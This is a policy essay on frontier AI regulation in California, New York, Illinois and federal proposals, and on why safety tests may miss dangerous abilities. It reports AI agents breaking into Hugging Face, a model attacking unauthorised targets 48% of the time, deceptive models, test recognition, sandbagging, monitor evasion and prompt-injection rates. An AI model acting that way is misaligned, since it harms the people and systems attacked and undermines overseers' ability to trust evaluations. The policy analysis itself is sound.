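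The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, comes closer to their trigger. Any developer that crosses 10^26 operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, it would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body. About five companies are that large. A company with no revenue would have only the basic duties, however much it spent.

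### How New York lost its ban

The RAISE Act was much stronger when the legislature passed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that version prohibited the release of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It covered developers that spent at least $100 million on compute, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

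Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the act before signing it, bringing it close to California's law. The changes cut fines by 90% and replaced the spending test, the trigger most like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, with a revenue test. KPMG's comparison, which uses the negotiated text, lists no ban on risky releases, so New York gave up the only rule in the three laws that could have stopped a dangerous model.

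Illinois forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but no rule in KPMG's comparison makes a model illegal because it is dangerous. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, similarly finds that California sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

### Disclosure as a first step

Two think-tank reports from this autumn defend the states' cautious start. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, concludes that regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up and because transparency holds developers to their own safety commitments.

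*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what policymakers need to know. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 produces evidence that should make this choice easier. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, while public bodies check their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step and recommends that California build up its capacity for outside evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also argues that early decisions, such as how much detail to require in a framework, will shape the system for years.

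If a company's reports revealed that a catastrophe was imminent, officials would need legal authority to respond. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 makes no provision for such an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, including its use inside the company, for 45 days at first and then for 90, after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. However, only the outside bodies that assess the very largest developers would have to alert the Secretary to such a danger.

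OpenAI has proposed putting the three state laws into federal law and then barring states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). That suggests the duties are workable, but also that they place little burden on a large developer. Howell (2026) objects in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that the developers of frontier models cannot manage the risks alone, and that the industries using AI matter just as much. This is a fair objection to relying only on developers, but Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose that.

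### A weak plan, faithfully followed

A company that writes its own safety framework can set an easy standard. Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that takes over a simulated company network in at least nine out of ten attempts. It could release Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three out of ten, without breaking that promise. A law that punishes broken promises may even encourage companies to promise less.

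OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent example of a company holding back a model under its own standard. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In late September its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Both problems concern how the model tends to behave, so a benchmark for hacking ability could easily have missed them.

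None of the three state laws sets a standard that would have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra. But SB 53 requires large developers to both publish their frameworks and comply with them. If a framework contains a standard like OpenAI's, the company breaks the law by releasing a model that fails it, and the attorney general can sue. The law therefore has some force even though the state never has to define a dangerous model.

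It is only one case, though, and a favourable one. OpenAI made the decision two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when it could expect close attention to its next release. The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, but nobody yet knows whether it would accept a year's delay while a competitor moved ahead. A company that lowered its standard so that it could release a model would probably not announce it.

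In an August 2026 plan, ARI proposed minimum federal standards for an adequate framework. That would answer the objection, but the government would have to decide what is adequate, which is close to the question that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to postpone. The standards could at first concern procedure, which the government could regulate without choosing a threshold score. They might require tests for hacking and biological weapons before every release, four weeks to run them, and a final decision by someone not responsible for sales.

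At least one developer's chief executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, wants to go further. In a June essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), he called for "more serious and binding regulation". He compared AI models to aircraft and wanted outside testing for all models above a compute threshold, with power to block or reverse a release. Such a law would again regulate models, and it would require an agreed standard, which the state laws do not need.

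### What an auditor would check

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor decides whether the company has substantially complied with the act, examines its internal controls, lists any material departures from the law and recommends improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report.

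Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a cybersecurity test before each release. An auditor could ask for the records, confirm that the test took place before the release date and check who approved the result. This would expose a company that had skipped the test or ignored the result, but might not expose one whose test was too easy. Cooley expects the audits to also verify that precautions work, and the act requires companies to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. But an auditor who only has to find substantial compliance can do so without deciding whether a model is dangerous.

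Checking procedures still has some value. An auditor can notice that a supposedly sealed test environment has an internet connection without knowing how the model works. For the harder task of judging how dangerous a model is, the California committee describes a different kind of review, proposed by Anthropic. An independent evaluator would receive the company's full risk report and its most capable models, then publish its own view of whether the company had judged the level of risk correctly. This would come much closer to auditing the danger itself, though it depends on tests that are still imperfect.

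An auditor's independence is difficult to guarantee because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois prohibits specified conflicts of interest. California's new law on voluntary assessments, SB 813, allows payment at market rates as long as it doesn't depend on the result, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). But even an auditor paid on those terms may hope that the developer will hire it again.

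METR faced a related problem when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on state senator Jerry McNerney's website, METR used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI gave it, and a model from the same family as the models that carried out the attack. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but it would have needed a lot of money to investigate without OpenAI's help. The FRONTIER Act would require a federal watchdog to report every year on whether auditors were still independent of the companies they audit.

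California may soon require more. In September Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors inside companies and emergency shutdowns, and legislators introduced several bills in December. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes one proposal. Another bill, SB 27, would limit how much of its computing power a company may use for AI research and set a minimum for spending on safety and security, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Inspectors could check compliance with both rules from the company's records, but compliance would not show whether the money had made any model safer.

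### Certification in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball also proposes a voluntary scheme in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or loss) over its customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal but generally not the developer. The protection would not extend to civil rights or consumer protection law. Since it covers only misuse by users, it would presumably not apply if a model attacked the hospital on its own.

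Ball prefers private bodies because a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants more than one so that they can try different methods and compete. Competition could also favour the most lenient certifier. Ball acknowledges this danger and includes safeguards against it, with the government overseeing the certifiers.

The exchange could attract companies, but it weakens their incentive to take precautions. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of losing a $5 billion lawsuit over misuse, its expected cost is $50 million a year, so a certificate that costs $20 million is a bargain. Now imagine a better filter that costs $10 million a year and halves the chance of losing such a lawsuit. A developer without the certificate would buy the filter, because it saves $25 million a year in expected costs. Once certified, the developer saves nothing by buying it and will do so only if the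 certifier insists. The certifier therefore has to find every worthwhile precaution that the threat of a lawsuit would have encouraged.

SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a similar system without the protection. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when the proposal came out. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that are competent to assess AI risks, but no developer has to use one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version would have set up a state commission to write a minimum standard for AI systems and a more demanding one. The enacted law mainly covers the assessors' qualifications.

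In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI opposes any immunity, safe harbor or presumption against liability, even for companies that comply with a mandatory federal regime. California's compromise seems better for now. A careful company can use its audit in court, and a hospital that was harmed can still argue that the auditor missed something. The drawback is that companies have less reason to volunteer for an audit than they would with full protection. But full protection would make sense only if certifiers could reliably recognise a dangerous model, and nobody has shown that they can.

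### Developers beyond the law's reach

A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among four subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to fail, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and because there are so few firms at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act also counts AI spending regardless of how a company's accountants classify it.

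Developers that really are small present a harder problem. A company that spent $50 million on a model specialised in biology would fall far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold, and probably below 10^26 operations as well. Open-weight developers can also escape a revenue test, since a company that gives its models away may earn little from them. The state laws apply to frontier models that operate within the state, even if the developer is abroad, but an attorney general has little power to enforce them against a company with no staff or property in the United States. Ball's certification scheme would not solve this either, since open-weight developers often could not promise a certifier that they would monitor use or keep safeguards in place.

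Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the largest companies. They write that strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They still want to regulate the leading companies, because the newest dangers will probably appear there first. Ball calls these early appearances a "preview" of what many more people will soon be able to do. The preview is useful only if people prepare, and Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models. If an open-weight model catches up six months after a frontier developer reports a new hacking ability, hospitals and power companies have those six months to repair their systems.

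## Whether tests can show what a model will do

A safety test that finds a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. If a model takes over a simulated company network, as Mythos Preview did, it is hard to dispute that the model has that ability. When testers find nothing, the model may lack the ability or they may have failed to bring it out, and the result alone does not show which. A developer whose tests miss a new hacking ability cannot warn hospitals about it.

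A test that finds no dangerous ability is weaker evidence than one that finds it, and how much weaker depends on how often the test would reveal the ability if it existed. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model can take over a hospital's network. If the test would reveal this ability 80% of the time and the testers find nothing, the regulator's estimate should fall to about 17%. If the test would reveal it only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 41%. With either test, a single successful takeover would raise the estimate to nearly 100%. Nobody knows the detection rate for a new frontier model, because working it out would require knowing what the model can do.

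Developers' safety plans tend to overlook this difference. If a model fails the proxy tasks, which stand in for real crimes, the developer treats it as safe to deploy. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that this step is an assumption.

### How testers miss an ability

Testers often stop a model before it has shown what it can do. Each token, or piece of text, that a model processes costs money, so testers limit how many it may use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these limits for six leading models and let them submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the limit from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points to the average score. Raising it from 1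 million to 10 million added about the same on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, though the team used only 12 of the problems and the gains varied a lot between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark that testers already run with generous limits, nearly doubling the limit added only 0.3 points.

The hacking results should worry regulators most. The team, most of whom work at the UK AISI, also looked at the institute's data from 71 short hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit. The institute's scores are therefore minimums, and a criminal group with more money might get better results from the same model. The testers told the models whether each attempt had succeeded, but a real attacker also finds out whether an exploit works.

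Newer models usually made better use of large budgets and solved harder tasks with them. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate the abilities of the newest models the most, and make progress look slower than it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about a test configuration unless it comes with an account of how the testers elicited the result.

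A test result can also go out of date because somebody changes the model. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can have effects that the original tests do not detect. In a study described by Bengio and colleagues, models fine-tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

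*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold (software that organises a model's work) raised one model to the top score on one measure but left another model's score unchanged. A regulator therefore can't test a model alone and add a standard allowance for whatever software customers build around it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that results for one version of a model do not carry over to later versions unless the company carefully tracks what has changed. The same review recommends that someone independent check the test software, because a low score may come from a fault in the test. OpenAI had to correct its GPT-6 Astra model's scores on a medical benchmark 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the test wrongly.

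### Dangers nobody thought to test

A model's failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if the model would also fail at the real crime. Suppose testers find that a model can't write a new exploit to break into a network. A criminal could still get into the same network by using the model to talk an employee into resetting a password. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers may be able to cover such alternatives when the danger is human misuse, by consulting people who understand criminals. But they see no way at present to show that testers have thought of every route open to a model acting on its own, which might use methods that would not occur to a person.

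This summer's events support them. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI responded by building a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its instructions allow. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in customers' versions, attacked something other than its authorised target 48% of the time. A tendency that common is easy to measure once somebody looks for it, but OpenAI designed this test only after the break-in.

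In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during its cybersecurity tests. The change means that earlier tests had left the company more confident than it should have been.

### Benchmarks that wear out

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a simple model to explain why a benchmark becomes less useful over time. A question cannot distinguish between the leading models if they all get it right or all get it wrong. Esposito and Zhang write a question's value as φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*), where θ is its difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* measures, from 0 to 1, how far the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability match. As models improve, *c* moves away from the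 difficulty of the old questions, so those questions become less useful. Writing harder ones takes experts who are scarce and expensive.

Replacing old benchmarks with new ones is only a partial fix, because many new ones are also saturated, meaning that the top models' scores have bunched together. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 were highly saturated, including about 55% of those more than five years old and 43% of those less than two years old. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

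A leaked hacking test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but a developer can make a model look safer than it is by training it to refuse the particular requests in a leaked test of refusals. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the current questions secret while publishing the procedure for writing and scoring them. The NSA keeps the questions in its classified hacking benchmark secret but does not publish the procedure.

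The format of the questions can also mislead testers. According to Bengio and colleagues, models can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using shortcuts, which inflates their scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that relying on multiple choice will lead testers to misjudge the risks from models' knowledge of weapons and hacking. Its experiments used safer topics, so they did not test this prediction.

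### Why a crash test works

A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 56 km/h will almost certainly protect them in a similar crash at 40 km/h. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* that engineers can infer this because they have a causal theory. Force equals mass times acceleration, and a car that stops from a lower speed slows down less violently, so the force on it is smaller. Engineers can therefore use one crash test to predict the results of many crashes they haven't tested. Drug researchers similarly know that body weight affects how much of a drug a patient needs, so they can choose trial patients accordingly.

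Stanovsky and colleagues argue that deep learning, the method behind today's general-purpose models, has no such theory. A model picks up any pattern that helps it predict its training data, and nobody can list the patterns it ends up using. A regulator therefore does not know which test cases would represent the rest.

They illustrate this with a talking toy. A regulator writes a short list of requests to check that the toy will refuse dangerous ones. By chance, all the dangerous requests contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A model could get full marks by refusing every request that contains "help", and then tell a child who asked for "instructions" how to build a bomb. The regulator could remove this pattern by adding more requests, but a longer list may contain a subtler one.

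Mathematical proof is not a practical alternative to testing for large models. Stanovsky and colleagues note that even proving that a language model always starts a sentence with a capital letter is a problem with no known efficient solution. They would instead require a person to approve decisions in high-risk uses and companies to warn users about possible failures in low-risk ones. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that governments now want.

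Stanovsky and colleagues are right about the missing theory, but they go too far in concluding that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is poorly understood, because trials on enough patients are good evidence about similar patients. The toy's maker could likewise collect a random sample of requests from real children, and a large enough sample would probably include dangerous requests that don't contain the word "help". Testing on this sample would not protect against someone deliberately looking for gaps, or against children starting to use the toy differently.

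The lack of a theory of deep learning also matters much less when a test finds a dangerous capability. A tester who sees Mythos Preview carry out a successful attack does not need to understand deep learning to conclude that the model can hack.

### Declaring the assumptions

*Declare and Justify*, published two months before *Beyond Benchmarks*, offers a partial answer. Testers without a causal theory can still state and defend their assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish these assumptions and the reasons for them, except where publication would help attackers, and to have outside experts review them.

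In the hospital example, a developer might assume that the attackers are criminals with ordinary skills, that they would have to follow steps like those in the simulation, and that the model would not do better with more computing power. A professional penetration tester could challenge the assumption about the steps. A reviewer could check the assumption about computing power by plotting the model's score against its token budget. The assumption is reasonable if the score has levelled off. If the score is still rising, as it was for all ten models in McFadyen and colleagues' hacking exercises, the developer has to test further or admit that the result is a minimum.

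The answer is only partial because Barnett and Thiergart think many of the assumptions cannot be defended yet. Some of the weakest are about forecasting. Developers watch for precursors, abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they see them. That works only if the precursor comes first and the gap is long enough for somebody to notice. No known method predicts how long the gap will be, and the jump in exploit-writing from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview suggests that it can be short.

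Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. They believe nobody can currently justify the key assumptions about models acting on their own, so a regulator who applied this rule strictly would stop much of today's frontier development. A government unwilling to go that far could still require the list and the review, which would at least show officials how much a passed test depends on guesswork.

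Some developers already write down part of the argument. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 sets out its claims one at a time, including that the model could not undermine the tests of its own alignment, so critics have something specific to dispute. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) warns that such documents can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company has already decided. Outside review makes that less likely. The reviewers of DeepMind's case, for example, noticed that DeepMind acknowledged commercial pressure to reduce oversight but did not commit to resisting it.

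### What 3,000 clean results prove

Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials on a random sample of the requests that real users will make, and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^3000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails less than about once in 1,000 requests. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a run without failures is 3 divided by the number of trials.

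A service that handles 100 million requests a day could stay within that limit of one failure per 1,000 requests and still fail 100,000 times a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but 3,000 trials cannot show that. Testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one failure a day. Running 3,000 trials might be plenty if a failure means a rude answer, but it would be far too few if a failure means a working exploit against a hospital.

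Random tests can understate the risk from attackers, who do not choose requests at random. If one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards, a random test of 3,000 requests has about a 0.3% chance of including one. But a criminal who finds such a request, or gets it from somebody else, can use it repeatedly until the developer blocks it.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the test inspired by the Hugging Face attack. A perfect record would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3% with 100 trials and about 0.3% with 1,000, but only for situations like those in the test. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

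### A certificate based on near misses

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing a legal certificate on statistical tests. Perl also co-wrote *Beyond Benchmarks*, so the proposal is partly an answer to Perl's earlier criticism. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs that the certificate covers. The developer would then have to show that the upper limit on its system's failure rate is no higher than the acceptable rate. The proposal is modelled on aviation, where the most critical functions may fail at most once in a billion hours.

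Their method uses near misses as well as failures, and testers don't need to see inside the system. In their main example, a car has to recognise pedestrians and brake. Testers take a picture that the system classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies, for example by adding glare. For each copy, they record how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the testers can estimate how often one would be high enough to cause an error, even if they have not seen an error yet. They repeat this for other pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

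Levy and Perl report that, for small networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, the method's estimates were within 1% of the exact answer and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That is impressive for a quick test, but an error anywhere near 1% would be far too large when the target is one in a billion. Their margin for sampling error is also so cautious that the basic formula would require about 2 billion billion samples to certify a rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence. A rate of one in 1,000 would take about 2.3 million, which is feasible. The braking example only illustrates the procedure, and they did not certify a real car.

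Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate depends on several assumptions. The confidence scores must follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical adjustment. Failures must come from random variation, not from an attacker. The sample must not miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The certificate no longer applies if people use the system in conditions the test did not cover.

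Language models fit these assumptions poorly. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution. In one comparison the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true value, but they have no formal guarantee without a normal distribution. The authority would also have to define the range of inputs, which is hard because people can type almost anything into a chatbot.

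The method therefore suits a component with one job, like a braking system, much better than a general-purpose model, and it does not protect against misuse. Its most useful idea for regulators is probably to require systems to meet a publicly set failure rate before deployment.

### When a model recognises the test

Everything so far depends on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. It may not do so if it can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that a simulated action has no real victims. It might also deliberately do worse on a test of a dangerous ability.

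*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AISI, is the best measurement so far of how well models can tell tests from real use. It collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. All three companies have since released more capable models, which probably recognise tests even better.

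These scores measure how well models can spot a test when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on how well models do so unprompted, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Small differences between models' scores also mean little, because the AI model that produced the real-use records accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed.

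Researchers disagree about how much this recognition changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) summarises experiments in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In one, adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on open-weight models, similar changes had little or no effect on the answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, it became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. At least for that model, an ordinary test would have made it look safer than it was.

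Testers often look for signs that a model is aware of being tested in what it writes while it reasons. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. That is encouraging, but counting mentions gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was "significant, and not always verbalized".

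Evaluation awareness has already left regulators with less evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026) identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo's preliminary tests had found no egregious misalignment, so it could have reported a pass. In 2025, Anthropic similarly withheld the full results of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model had often recognised the scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). Both decisions were honest, but a law that requires a test result before release would need a rule for cases where testers don't trust their results.

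A model's awareness that it is being tested is mainly a problem for tests of propensity. If a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, it has that ability whether or not it knew about the test. A poor score on a capability test is less reliable evidence that the ability is missing, because the model may have underperformed on purpose. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this without the monitors noticing. The monitors therefore might not catch deliberate underperformance, though the result does not show that Astra underperforms unprompted.

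Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of test awareness next to each safety result, so that readers know how much to trust the result. Testers can also make tests more realistic. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, which should be harder for a model to tell from real work than an invented scenario about blackmail. Researchers with access to a model's internal signals can also adjust them. In one experiment, researchers did this to make a model they had trained to recognise tests behave as it did with real users. Outside evaluators would need white-box access to do the same.

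### What tests are good for

Tests are more reliable for comparing two models than for judging one on its own, because many of the errors affect both. In the simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody can tell from it how often Astra will misbehave for customers. If the newer model is better at recognising tests, that may explain part of its improvement. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models with the same computing budget, and over a wide range of budgets, because a newer model may do better only when it has more computing power.

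The choice of test can also favour one model over another. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks that automated attackers had developed against its earlier models. The earlier models were bound to do worse, as OpenAI acknowledges. To make the test fairer, it took half of the jailbreaks from an attacker that it had not used in training Astra.

Tests can also give early warning, which requires finding an ability rather than ruling one out. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI realised that the model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It encrypted stored copies of the model, restricted its internal use and paused work that did not meet the new rules. A false warning would have lost OpenAI some time and money, but a missed one could have done much more harm to other people.

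Testers are also good at finding weak safeguards, particularly when they imitate a persistent attacker. In one of OpenAI's tests, automated attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series. A longer series is harder to pass, just as a real attacker would be harder to resist over more attempts.

OpenAI also tests for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to take control of a model that reads it. The share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. At the new rate, about 2,100 of every million similar attacks would still succeed. But developers can try to repair each failure that testers find before a criminal finds it, and can run the same attack on later models to check that the repair has lasted. As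 more developers train against that attack, passing the test becomes weaker evidence of how a model will handle attacks that nobody has tried yet.

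## What counts as harm, and compared with what

Suppose testers find that a model raises a novice's chance of making a virus from 2% to 3%, and nobody disputes the result. A regulator still can't tell whether to restrict the model. The increase is large compared with using a library, but there may be no increase compared with using a model that is already on sale. An extra percentage point might be intolerable for a virus that could kill thousands of people but not for one that causes a cold. The harm may also fall outside the law, if the law covers only certain kinds of disaster. More tests would not settle these questions, because somebody has to choose which harms matter, what to compare the model with and how much risk to accept.

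### More than 50 people in one incident

California's SB 53 puts numbers on harm. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of the harm has to come from a single incident. The model also has to have done at least one of the following:

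- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Legislators settled on 50 through negotiation. An earlier draft of California's bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also gives 100 as New York's figure, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition. Legislators have to set a threshold somewhere, and there is no scientific reason to prefer 50 to 100.

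The single-incident requirement excludes more harm than the numerical threshold does. If a chatbot encouraged 1,000 vulnerable people to harm themselves in separate conversations, each case would presumably be its own incident, and none would come near the threshold. The condition about human supervision also seems to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs a model through every step, because the criminal is supervising it. This would be so even if the attack destroyed $2 billion of equipment. That seems inconsistent with the law's own findings, which include AI-enabled hacking and malicious use among the dangers.

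SB 53 sets a lower threshold for some incidents that developers must report. One injury is enough if the developer has lost control of a model or somebody has stolen its weights. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would apparently have had to report it only if the agents had also deceived the company in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law does not address bias, misinformation or privacy. These omissions are defensible, because developers can more easily plan a test for help with biological weapons than one for damage to public debate, and other laws already cover discrimination and privacy. Bengio and colleagues made a similar choice in 2026, limiting their report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaving out bias, privacy, copyright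 and the environment, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. But a narrow definition could lead officials to treat the harms it includes as the only serious ones.

### What Europe calls systemic

The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition includes no death toll or sum of money. A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *EU UK AI Navigator* adds that harm may be physical, psychological, societal or economic.

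Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have to consider a long list of examples when they look for systemic risks. The list, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes public mental health, privacy, discrimination, democratic processes, the concentration of power and animal welfare.

This breadth is a little misleading, because a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A chatbot does not need frontier abilities to make lonely teenagers more depressed, so its developer could argue that this risk is not systemic. The standard also rises as the best models improve, so an ability that counts as high-impact this year may stop counting once newer models surpass it, even though it is just as harmful as before.

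The table applies both definitions to some invented cases. A court might read the texts differently.

| Case | "Catastrophic risk" in California | "Systemic risk" in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a pathogen that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal supervises a model through an attack that destroys $2 billion of equipment | Probably not | Yes |
| 1,000 people harm themselves after separate conversations with a chatbot | No | Possibly, as a risk to public mental health |
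| Hiring software built on a model rejects qualified women | No | Possibly, if the risk is specific to the most advanced models |

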